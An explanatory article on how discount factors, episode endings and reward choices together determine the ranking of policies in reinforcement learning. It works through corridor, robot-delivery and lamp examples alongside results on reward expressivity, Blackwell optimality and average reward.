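# Discount factors, episode endings and transition-dependent discounting as ways of specifying tasks in reinforcement learning

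## Rewards, discounts and the ranking of policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. People usually describe the agent's task by its rewards, such as a point for reaching the goal or a penalty for falling off a ledge. The designer also has to decide how much later rewards count and when the counting stops. Designers mostly weight later rewards with a discount factor, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each further step into the future. To set when the counting stops, they divide the agent's experience into episodes that end. Changing either choice may change which behaviour is best, even if every reward stays the same.

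### A corridor with two exits

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) works through the example of a vertical corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. It leaves through the top exit by moving up from cell 1, and through the bottom exit by moving down from cell 3. We assume it starts in cell 1.

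A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while other policies randomise. Three cells and two actions give eight deterministic policies, but these produce only four different paths from cell 1, because the action assigned to a cell the agent never enters makes no difference. The agent can leave immediately by the top, walk straight down and leave by the bottom, move back and forth forever between cells 1 and 2, or go down to cell 2 and then move back and forth forever between cells 2 and 3.

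Next comes the reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and not on how the agent got there. Murphy puts a reward of 1 on leaving by the bottom exit and 0 on everything else. The return of a trajectory (one particular run of states and actions) is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Murphy gives two reasons for choosing a value below 1. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction can go on forever, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen.

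Since the environment or the policy may involve chance, one policy can produce many trajectories. Its value is the average of their returns, weighted by probability, counted from the start state. In the corridor nothing is random, so the policy that walks straight down has value γ², or 0.81 at γ = 0.9, and the other behaviours have value 0. Ranking all policies by this number gives the policy ordering, which is the thing that rewards, discounts and endings jointly produce. (Many authors draw the start state from a distribution. That changes nothing of substance, because one can always add an extra start state from which every action leads to that distribution.)

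The corridor is an episodic task because reaching an exit ends the episode, and a new one begins at the start. Formally, each exit is usually treated as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever, so that the infinite sum of rewards is still defined. A continuing task, such as keeping a building at a steady temperature, has no such ending, and designers score it by either discounted reward or average reward per step. Even in an episodic task, an episode may never end, as happens in the corridor with the two shuttling behaviours, which never reach an exit.

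### Value as a weighted count of visits

There is a second way to write a policy's value, and it makes the separate jobs of discount and reward much easier to see. Instead of walking along a trajectory and adding up rewards, count how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. This count is the discounted occupancy:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at time t)

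Each visit to the pair (s, a) at time t contributes γᵗ · R(s, a) to the return. Collect all the contributions of one pair, and R(s, a) comes out as a common factor in front of ρ(s, a). So the value is

V = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a),

with the sum running over all state–action pairs. That is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the reward and the occupancy: multiply entry by entry, then add. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use this form to construct a reward for a desired ranking of policies: they compute each policy's occupancy, then solve for a reward whose dot products fall in the right order. (If the reward also depends on the next state, its average over next states takes the place of R(s, a).)

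Summing the geometric series for the corridor gives four vectors, one for each behaviour. Every entry that the table leaves out is zero.

| What the agent does | Discounted occupancy | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves by the top exit | (1, up): 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks down, leaves by the bottom exit | (1, down): 1; (2, down): γ; (3, down): γ² | 1; 0.5; 0.25 | 1; 0.9; 0.81 |
| Shuttles between cells 1 and 2 | (1, down): 1/(1−γ²); (2, up): γ/(1−γ²) | 1.33; 0.67 | 5.26; 4.74 |
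| Goes down, shuttles between cells 2 and 3 | (1, down): 1; (2, down): γ/(1−γ²); (3, up): γ²/(1−γ²) | 1; 0.67; 0.33 | 1; 4.74; 4.26 |

The vectors in this table depend only on the environment, the policy and γ. The reward then assigns one weight to each entry. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the first row unchanged and raises the total of each shuttling row from 2 to 10. Changing the reward changes only the weights, not the entries. An entry with a negative weight counts against the policy.

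The effect of discounting is often smaller than in a corridor where some policies run forever and others stop at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rescales the occupancy so that its entries sum to one and computes it for a machine-replacement problem in which the machine starts in good condition. Without discounting, the optimal policy spends 66.67% of its time in the good state. Discounting raises this share to 68.97% because it gives more weight to steps near the start.

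*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the occupancies of all policies in a finite environment, including randomising ones, fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in a space with one dimension per state–action pair. A reward defines a direction in that space, and the best policies are those whose occupancies lie furthest along it. Changing the reward changes this direction, while changing γ changes the shape of the polytope.

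Two policies with the same occupancy vector therefore tie under every possible reward. The four corridor policies that begin by leaving through the top exit share an occupancy vector, so no designer can choose a reward that ranks one of them above another.

### Three meanings of "task"

So far "task" has meant whatever the reward and discount produce. To check whether a reward produces what the designer wanted, we need to describe what the designer wanted without mentioning reward. Abel and colleagues do this with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has in mind something Bob should learn to do, and she separately has to choose a signal that gets him to do it.

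The traditional way to describe the task Alice has in mind is to name the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this makes the problem almost trivial, because every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward. Naming only the best policy also leaves out how the other policies compare. Abel and colleagues take a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the task is to reach the goal as fast as possible. An agent that stays at the start forever and one that walks straight into the fire both fail, but Alice surely doesn't consider them equally bad. Abel and colleagues therefore offer three richer descriptions.

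The simplest kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, in which Alice sorts the deterministic policies into good and bad. On the stricter reading, a reward expresses her choice if all the good policies tie for the highest value from the start state and every bad one has a lower value. On a looser reading, the good policies may differ in value as long as each beats every bad one. Suppose Alice wants Bob out of the corridor and doesn't care which exit he uses. A reward of 1 at each exit satisfies the looser reading for any γ above 0, since the value is 1 for leaving by the top exit, γ² for leaving by the other, and 0 for shuttling. The stricter reading requires a tie, so the reward that expresses the task depends on the discount: the reward at the top exit must be lowered to γ², which is 0.81 when γ is 0.9 and 0.25 when γ is 0.5.

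Alice may instead have a partial ordering of policies. She might judge some excellent, some passable and some unacceptable, and leave many pairs uncompared. A reward expresses this ordering if the policies' values from the start state agree with every comparison she made. In the corridor, she might rank policies that take the bottom exit above those that take the top exit, and both above policies that never leave.

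Alice may instead care about what happens, whichever policy produced it. She can then give a partial ordering of trajectories, which ranks runs of some fixed length N. A reward expresses this ordering if the discounted returns over those N steps fall in the same order. With N = 3, for example, she could compare walking straight down and out with going down one cell, coming back up, and leaving by the top. No deterministic policy of the kind above produces the second run, because the run takes different actions on its two visits to cell 1, but Alice can still rank it. Both runs reach an exit on the third step, so γ weights their exit rewards equally. If only exits give reward, then any γ above 0 ranks the two runs the same way.

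In all three cases, the numbers matter only for how they rank policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this with terms from linguistics. Reward is the syntax, a notation that can be written in several ways, and the preference over behaviour is the semantics, or what the notation means. Doubling every reward in the corridor therefore leaves the meaning unchanged.

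Skalse and Abate think it is reasonable to demand a full ranking of policies, even though only one gets deployed. In a complex environment such as a robotics problem, training seldom finds the optimal policy, so the designer relies on the reward to sort the imperfect policies that training does find. That seems right, though it supports ordering the likely candidates more than it supports ranking every policy. Alice's partial orderings have the advantage that she can leave the other policies unranked.

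### Who chooses the discount

Abel and colleagues assume that γ is part of the environment. Alice is given the discount along with the states and transition probabilities, and can choose only the reward. This is common practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), on inferring rewards from behaviour, likewise keeps γ in the model when it removes the reward. Fixing γ also fixes the occupancy vectors, so each of Alice's comparisons becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, which standard software can solve.

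Others treat the discount as part of what the designer specifies. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the environment by states, actions and transition probabilities alone. The task is specified separately and includes the discount, which may differ from one transition to the next. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as a reward together with γ. Murphy notes in passing that a proper choice of γ is up to the designer, just as the reward is. Even Abel and colleagues remark that Alice "perhaps chooses" γ.

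Whether γ belongs to the environment or to the objective is a matter of convention, but the choice changes what a theorem claims. If γ belongs to the environment, "no reward expresses this task" means that no reward expresses it at that particular γ. If γ belongs to the objective, it means that no reward expresses it at any γ, a much stronger claim. Keeping the discount out of the environment, as White does, makes it easier to distinguish these two claims.

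Changing the discount can change the ranking of policies even when the reward stays the same. If the reward is 0.5 at the top exit of the corridor, 1 at the bottom exit and 0 elsewhere, then leaving by the top is worth 0.5 and leaving by the bottom is worth γ². The bottom exit therefore ranks higher only when γ is above about 0.71. With this reward, the ranking matches Alice's preference for the bottom exit at γ = 0.9 and reverses it at γ = 0.5.

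The other question is which rankings the designer can reach when she can also choose the reward. At γ = 0.5, Alice can raise the bottom reward to 3, which makes that route worth 0.75 and ranks it first again. She can get any ranking of the four behaviours at any γ strictly between 0 and 1, because each row of the table has a nonzero entry that is zero in all the other rows: (1, up), (3, down), (2, up) and (3, up). She can set those four rewards independently and leave the rest at zero. She loses this freedom only at γ = 0, where the three behaviours that begin by moving down have identical vectors.

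In this corridor, changing the discount can change how a given reward ranks the four behaviours, but every ranking is still achievable with a suitable reward unless γ = 0. Larger environments usually restrict the possible rankings more, because policies share most of their visits and a reward that raises the value of one policy also raises the value of similar ones. Abel and colleagues prove that each of their three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express, including one that remains inexpressible whatever the value of γ.

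## How a constant discount reorders policies when the reward stays the same

In the corridor, a reward twice as large but two steps further away ranked first only when γ was above about 0.71. A longer delay requires a higher γ. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten steps later. Waiting is worth 2γ¹⁰, which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933. At γ = 0.9 waiting is worth 0.70, so the agent should take the immediate reward. At γ = 0.95 it is worth 1.20, so the agent should wait. A reward b that comes n steps after a smaller reward a ranks first when γ > (a/b)^(1/n).

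Raising γ always moves the ranking towards the more patient policy when the choice is between two single rewards, but not always when a positive reward is followed by a negative one. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Another gives 0, then 6, then −8, so its value is 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Below that range, the 6 is discounted too heavily to beat an immediate 1, and above it, the −8 cancels too much of the 6. They also prove that two actions are enough to divide the range of γ into any odd number of intervals, at any chosen points, with the best action switching at each point. A designer who finds that the same action is best at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 therefore can't assume that it is best in between.

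Discounting can make it optimal never to reach a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a line of six positions with the goal at one end. Walking there from the other end costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the walk costs 15 in total and the cost of staying is infinite. With discounting, the total cost of staying is 1/(1−γ), and solving the paper's inequality shows that this is less than the discounted cost of walking for any γ between 0 and about 0.916.

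### The horizon and the length of a step

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which practitioners often treat as the agent's horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes an equivalent setting without discounting, in which an outside event ends the task with probability 1−γ after every step. Each policy's expected total reward in this setting equals its discounted value, and the task lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

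The horizon is only a rule of thumb, because rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and that step and all later ones make up 37% of the total weight. Whether those rewards change a decision depends on their size. At γ = 0.92 the horizon is 12.5 steps, longer than the ten-step delay in the first example, yet the agent should still take the reward of 1 because the later reward of 2 is worth only 0.87. If the later reward were 1,000, waiting would already be better at γ = 0.51, where the horizon is about two steps.

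A designer can calculate how many steps matter more carefully by starting from the error they can accept. Dewanto and Gallagher show that ignoring everything after τ steps changes a policy's value by at most γ^τ · r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. If γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this bound falls below 1 after 459 steps and below 0.01 after 917.

The discount also depends on how long a step lasts. *Stabilization Learning* (2026), a paper on control theory and machine learning, uses continuous time. The weight of a future cost shrinks at a steady rate β, so the discount γ is e^(−β) over one unit of time and e^(−βΔ) over a step of length Δ. A designer who makes the steps ten times shorter therefore needs the tenth root of the old discount to keep the same preference, which changes 0.99 to about 0.999.

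If each step were a tenth as long, leaving γ at 0.99 would shrink the horizon from 100 of the old steps to 10. In the first example, the reward of 2 would be 100 steps away instead of 10, and its value would fall from 1.81 to 0.73. The agent should then take the reward of 1, although neither the rewards nor the real waiting time has changed. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this dependence on step length to interest rates, which are larger per year than per month.

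Pitis also points out that values are very sensitive to γ when it is close to 1. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward that continues forever by over 10%, because 1/(1−γ) goes from 100 to about 111. An equal increase from 0.500 to 0.501 adds only 0.2%. A change this small can reorder policies, since a reward of 1 per step forever beats a single immediate reward of 105 only if γ is above about 0.9905.

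### When γ is close enough to 1

In a finite environment, the reordering eventually stops as γ rises. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for every γ from some threshold up to 1, it has the highest value from every state. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite environment with a Markov reward has at least one such policy.

Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof that, in a finite environment, the order of all deterministic policies, and not just which one is best, stays fixed once γ is close enough to 1. A policy's value in each state is that state's expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them expresses each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points.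 A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there are finitely many pairs to compare and finitely many points where a pair can change places. Above the last such point below 1, the order no longer changes.

The last crossing depends on the environment, in particular on how long actions take to pay off. For a choice between 1 now and 2 after n steps, it is at γ = 0.933 when n = 10, 0.9931 when n = 100, and 0.9993 when n = 1,000. No single γ is therefore high enough for every environment. A designer who doesn't know how long an action's consequences take to arrive can't tell whether a given γ is above the last crossing.

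A policy that is not Blackwell-optimal can also be optimal at the same discount factor as one that is. Grand-Clément and Petrik add a third action to their example, with value (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The action that gives a reward of 1 immediately is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but at γ = 3/4 the third action also has value 1, so an algorithm run at that discount could return either. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 here, and observe that earlier researchers often confused it with the lower threshold, here 1/2.

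They also derive an upper bound on this factor for any finite environment whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers, but the bound is so close to 1 that it is hard to use numerically. For an environment with three states, deterministic moves, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound is 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. The factor itself may be far lower, and they suggest looking for tighter bounds in future work.

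### Average reward

Designers of continuing tasks can avoid choosing γ by scoring a policy on its long-run average reward per step. Multiplying a discounted value by 1−γ gives a weighted average of the rewards, which tends to the long-run average as γ approaches 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this fact to solve average-reward problems approximately, by solving a discounted problem with γ close to 1.

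Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell optimal, because rewards collected over a finite time don't affect a long-run average. In the corridor with a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom exit, for example, all four behaviours have an average reward of 0, since the agent collects the 1 at most once. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the same happens in any episodic task modelled with a zero-reward absorbing state, and they recommend Blackwell optimality for such tasks.

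In a continuing task, average reward and discounted value can rank policies differently. Suppose an agent at a junction can choose between two loops, each of which returns to the junction after eleven steps. The early loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the late loop gives a reward of 2 on its last. From the junction, the late loop has the higher discounted value only if γ is above 0.933, as in the first example. Its average reward is higher for every γ, at 2/11 per step against 1/11 for the early loop.

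The disagreement disappears if discounted value is measured differently. Instead of using the value at the junction, take the average value over all states, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there. These shares are the policy's stationary distribution, d. White derives the result in a few lines. Write v for the list of state values, r for the expected reward in each state, and P for the transition probabilities under the policy. Then:

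v = r + γPv

d·v = d·r + γ d·Pv

d·v = d·r + γ d·v

d·v = (d·r)/(1−γ)

The third line holds because a stationary distribution stays the same after one more step, so dP = d. Every policy's score is therefore its average reward, d·r, multiplied by the same factor, 1/(1−γ), so changing γ cannot reorder the policies. Dewanto and Gallagher credit the identity to a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues.

At γ = 0.9, the early loop is worth 1.46 from the junction and the late loop 1.02. With the stationary weights, the scores are 0.91 and 1.82. The order changes because the stationary weights include states near the end of the late loop, where the reward of 2 is only a step or two away. At the junction, where the agent chooses, that reward is ten steps away. White points out that the identity also requires a constant γ, because discounts that vary between transitions change the weight of some rewards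 more than others.

### The dispute over discounting in continuing tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that designers should stop using discounted value as the objective for large continuing tasks. They start from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one with the highest value in every state. It leaves many pairs of policies unranked, because one may be better from some states and worse from others. This isn't a problem if the agent can represent every possible policy, since one of them is always best from every state. But large problems require function approximation, in which a compact model such as a neural network replaces a full table of states and actions. Such a model usually can't represent the best policy, and there may be no best one among those it can represent.

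Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, that look identical to the agent, so it has to behave the same way in both. Action x gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and action y gives the reverse. Whatever the agent does, the next state is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6.

| Policy | Value from A, γ = 0.5 | Value from B, γ = 0.5 | Value from A, γ = 0.9 | Value from B, γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
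|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 1.4 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Always y | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 0.6 |

At γ = 0.5, x is better from A and y is better from B. Choosing randomly between them doesn't resolve the conflict, because giving x more probability raises the value from A but lowers it from B. When γ exceeds 5/6, y is better from both states. It is also better under the average-reward criterion, which doesn't require choosing γ.

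One way to get a single ranking is to assign a weight to each state and maximise the weighted value. Naik and colleagues consider several choices of weights:

- Weighting by the start states gives too much importance to the beginning of the agent's life, they argue, because a long-lived agent may never see those states again.
- Weighting by the stationary distribution turns the objective into average reward, by the identity above.
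- Any other fixed weights amount to evaluating the agent on a different problem, with a different start distribution.

Letting γ approach 1 also leads back to average reward. But an algorithm has to run at some particular γ, how high γ must be is unknown, and most algorithms become less stable as γ gets closer to 1. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly. They accept that a discount might still be useful as a parameter of the learning algorithm, separate from the goal. They also warn that standard methods such as Q-learning do not maximise average reward, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. In their example, such a method prefers a reward of 2 five steps later to an immediate reward of 1 only when γ is high enough.

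The most direct reply is to fix a start distribution. Every policy then has a single value, so any two policies can be compared and the formal problem disappears. Naik and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that start states are the wrong ones to weight. The title of their paper seems too strong, since discounted value from a fixed start distribution is an objective that can be maximised. Their argument shows only that the state-by-state definition doesn't provide one.

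A drawback of fixing the start is that the ranking then depends on the start chosen. In the two-state example at γ = 0.5, x ranks first if the probability of starting in A is above 0.6, and y ranks first if it is below. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) also notes that a policy trained for one start distribution may not be optimal for another. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adopts the fixed-start objective and adds that the learner must be able to return to the start, unless one makes strong assumptions about the environment. A simulator can provide such resets, but they are usually unavailable to an agent that runs a data centre's cooling for years, which is the kind of task Naik and colleagues have in mind.

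Another reply is that some discounts reflect a real feature of the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher mention inflation, a preference for earlier rewards, and the risk that an outside event will end the task. In those cases later rewards are worth less, and maximising average reward would discard information the designer wants to keep. The objection applies more clearly to a γ introduced only to keep an infinite sum finite.

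Average reward can also require the designer to decide how to weight the states, which is the problem it is supposed to solve. Naik and colleagues assume that a policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where the agent starts. But if an environment has separate regions that the agent can't leave, the average reward may depend on the starting region, and one policy can then be better from some states and worse from others.

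Average reward is also harder to work with mathematically. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that a tiny change in a policy can make its average reward jump. Discounting guarantees that repeated updates bring a table of value estimates closer to the correct values, because each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) identifies the lack of this guarantee as the main technical difficulty with average reward.

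Some recent work has nevertheless taken up the recommendation. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the case against discounting in continuing tasks, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites Naik and colleagues when explaining why its simulated sellers maximise average reward. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that few deep-learning algorithms exist so far for this objective. According to *EVAL* (2025), earlier studies found that average-reward methods outperformed discounted ones on simulated control tasks. Those results are a reason to try average-reward algorithms, but a designer can't use them to decide whether later rewards should count for less.

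## Choosing the reward and a constant discount together

A designer usually chooses the reward as well as γ, and can often make up for an unsuitable γ by changing the reward. If the designer only cares which policies are best, any γ strictly between 0 and 1 will work with a suitable reward. If the ranking of the other policies matters too, some rankings can be achieved only at certain values of γ, and others can't be achieved at any value.

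### Every discount allows the same sets of best policies

Suppose Alice only wants to specify which policies are optimal. She lists at least one allowed action for each state and sets the reward to 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others. A policy that takes only allowed actions has value 0 from every state, while a policy that might take any other action in some state has a negative value from that state. The optimal policies are therefore exactly those that take only allowed actions.

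Skalse and Abate use this reward to prove that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if a list of this kind defines it. For the other direction, any reward gives such a list, which allows in each state the actions that have the highest value when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The optimal policies are those that choose only among these actions. The condition does not depend on γ, so changing the discount does not change which sets of policies can be optimal sets.

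Their result concerns policies that are optimal from every state, whereas Alice judges policies from the start state only. The argument extends to her case. Write V\*(s) for the highest value any policy can achieve from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on. The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is what the agent loses by choosing a, and it is never negative. Adding up these losses along the way gives a policy's total shortfall from the start:

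V\*(start) − V(start) = Σ ρ(s, a) · [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

For any γ above 0, the discounted occupancy ρ(s, a) is positive exactly when the policy has some chance of reaching s and taking a there. The shortfall is therefore zero exactly when the policy takes only allowed actions in the states it can reach. The policy can reach the same states whatever γ is. So if some reward produces a certain set of optimal policies at γ = 0.99, the 0/−1 reward built from its allowed actions produces the same set at γ = 0.3. The argument fails only at γ = 0, where nothing after the first action counts.

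In the corridor, with a reward of 0.5 at the top exit and 1 at the bottom exit, the bottom exit was best only when γ was above about 0.71. If Alice instead gives −1 for moving up and 0 for moving down, walking straight down is best even at γ = 0.01.

γ still matters in practice. To write the 0/−1 reward, a designer must already know the right action in every state, and a designer who knows that hardly needs reinforcement learning. Designers more often reward outcomes, such as reaching an exit, and leave the agent to discover the actions. If Alice can reward only outcomes, she may not be able to cancel the effect of γ.

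The limits on optimal sets also hold at every γ. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always go in the same direction, whichever it is. If going left everywhere and going up everywhere are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal actions in every cell, so a zigzag is optimal too. A Markov reward also can't make a randomising policy the only optimal one. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is always playing rock.

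The first example is less of a problem when the agent always starts in the same cell and never slips. Alice can allow all four directions in the start cell and only "left" in the cells straight to the left of it, and likewise for the other three directions. Every optimal policy then keeps going in one direction from the start, although it might choose other directions in cells it never enters.

### Some rankings need a high enough discount

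Two discounts that agree on the best policy may rank the other policies differently. With a reward of −1 for moving up in the corridor, walking down is worth 0 and leaving by the top is worth −1 at any discount. Shuttling between cells 1 and 2 is worth −0.67 at γ = 0.5 and −4.74 at γ = 0.9, and shuttling between cells 2 and 3 is worth −0.33 and −4.26. Leaving by the top therefore ranks last at γ = 0.5 and second at γ = 0.9. Alice can get the ranking she wants by changing the reward, because for any ranking of the four behaviours and any γ strictly between 0 and 1, some reward in the corridor produces that ranking.

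In other environments no reward can correct it. Suppose a robot carries medicine to a hospital ward. At the start it can take the long way round (action b), which always reaches the ward but takes one extra step, or a short cut (action c), which reaches the ward at once with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the robot stuck in a dead end worth 0. In the ward it gives the right dose (action p) or the wrong dose (action q), and the episode ends.

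Four policies result, and Alice ranks them

bp ≻ cp ≻ cq ≻ bq.

She most wants the robot to be certain of delivering the right dose, and least wants it to be certain of delivering the wrong one. Taking the short cut ranks in between with either dose, because half the time the patient gets no medicine.

A reward of 10 for the right dose, 0 for the wrong dose and 1 for taking the short cut expresses this ranking at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.4:

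| Policy | Weight on the dose | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bp: long way, right dose | γ² | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| cp: short cut, right dose | γ/2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| cq: short cut, wrong dose | γ/2 | 1 | 1 |
| bq: long way, wrong dose | γ² | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.4 every other reward fails too. Let P and Q be the rewards for the right and wrong dose. When we compare two policies that take the same route, all the rewards along that route cancel, which leaves

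V(bp) − V(bq) = γ²(P − Q)

V(cp) − V(cq) = (γ/2)(P − Q).

Alice places cp above cq, so P must be larger than Q. She also places both of them between bp and bq, so the difference in value between bp and bq must be larger than the difference between cp and cq. This requires γ² > γ/2, or γ > ½. At γ = 0.4 the weights are 0.16 and 0.2, so the dose matters more after the short cut than after the long way, whatever rewards Alice chooses. For any γ above ½, the simplest reward that works is +1 for the right dose, −1 for the wrong dose and 0 for everything else, which gives bp, cp, cq and bq the values γ², γ/2, −γ/2 and −γ².

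If the short cut succeeds with probability w and the long way takes n extra steps, the ranking requires γⁿ > w. With ten extra steps and w = ½, γ must be above 0.933. Preferring a reward of 2 ten steps later to an immediate 1 had the same threshold, but Alice could have lowered it by raising the later reward. She can't do that here, because the robot collects the same P or Q by either route.

Setting γ close to 1 allows some rankings but rules out others that a lower γ permits. The ranking cp ≻ bp ≻ bq ≻ cq requires the opposite inequality, so it is possible only when γ is below ½. The +1/−1 reward produces it at γ = 0.4, with values of 0.2, 0.16, −0.16 and −0.2.

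### Why the rest of the ranking matters

At γ = 0.4, Alice can still make bp the only optimal policy. She gives a reward of 0 for b and p and −1 for c and q, which makes the policy values 0 for bp, −0.16 for bq, −1 for cp and −1.2 for cq. If training finds the optimal policy, the robot does what she wants, but bq, the policy she considers worst, ranks second.

This matters because training may not find the optimum. That is one reason Subramani and colleagues compare ways of stating objectives by the policy orderings they can produce. Suppose the robot can't read the labels and always gives the wrong dose. Alice would then want it to take the short cut, because it might never arrive that way. With the 0/−1 reward at γ = 0.4, training leads it to take the long way and deliver the wrong dose every time. No other reward would fix this at γ = 0.4, because with weights of 0.16 and 0.2, any reward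 that ranks bp above cp and the right dose above the wrong one also ranks bq above cq. At γ = 0.9, the reward in the table gives cq a value of 1 and bq a value of 0, so the robot takes the short cut. Alice should therefore consider the learner's likely mistakes before settling on γ.

### A task that no discount can express

Alice cannot express some tasks even when she can choose both the reward and γ. Abel and colleagues give the example of a task modelled on XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The task has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state.

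To make this concrete, suppose an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, whatever it does, and turns the lamp in each room on or off. The state tells it only which room it is in. Alice wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't mind which. Write V(on, off) for the value of turning the first lamp on and the second off. The agent visits each room equally often under all four policies, so

V(on, off) + V(off, on) = V(on, on) + V(off, off).

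The two sides are equal because each includes the reward for "on" and for "off" in each room exactly once, with the same weight for that room on both sides. Changing γ changes these weights, but the two sides stay equal. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

The equation may fail when actions affect where the agent goes, but the task is still inexpressible. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. If both reach both rooms, then "on" and "off" are both optimal in each room, so all four policies are optimal. If one of them never enters the second room, its choice there makes no difference, so it has the same value as an unacceptable policy. Abel and colleagues state the result for every choice of transition probabilities and, separately, for every choice of γ. Subramani and colleagues adapt the XOR proof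 to policy orderings and use it to show the limits of several other ways of specifying objectives.

The same equation explains why the two readings of a set of acceptable policies differ. Suppose Alice wants at least one lamp on. On the looser reading, acceptable policies may differ in value, so a reward of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" is enough. On the stricter reading, the three acceptable policies must have equal value. By the equation, the fourth policy, with both lamps off, then has that value too, so no reward works.

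Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a geometric condition for the looser reading. The weighted averages of the good policies' occupancy vectors form a region called their convex hull, and the bad policies' vectors have a convex hull too. A single reward with a pass mark can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when the two hulls share no points. In the lamp task they do share one, because the midpoint of the two good policies' vectors is also the midpoint of the two bad policies' vectors.

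Two rewards, each with its own threshold, can express some tasks that a single reward cannot. In Miura's example, at γ = 0.9, one reward counts the uses of an action and must total at least 2, while the other counts the same uses negatively and must total at least −8. Applied to the lamps, this means the discounted number of times the agent chooses "on" must be between 2 and 8. That number is 10 with both lamps on, 0 with both off, and 5.26 or 4.74 with one on, so only the policies with exactly one lamp on are acceptable. The thresholds depend on γ, because at γ = 0.5 having both lamps on gives a total of only 2, and the upper limit of 8 would exclude nothing. Miura also proves that enough rewards of this kind can express any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy has the same occupancy as an unacceptable one. This requires at most one reward per unacceptable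 policy.

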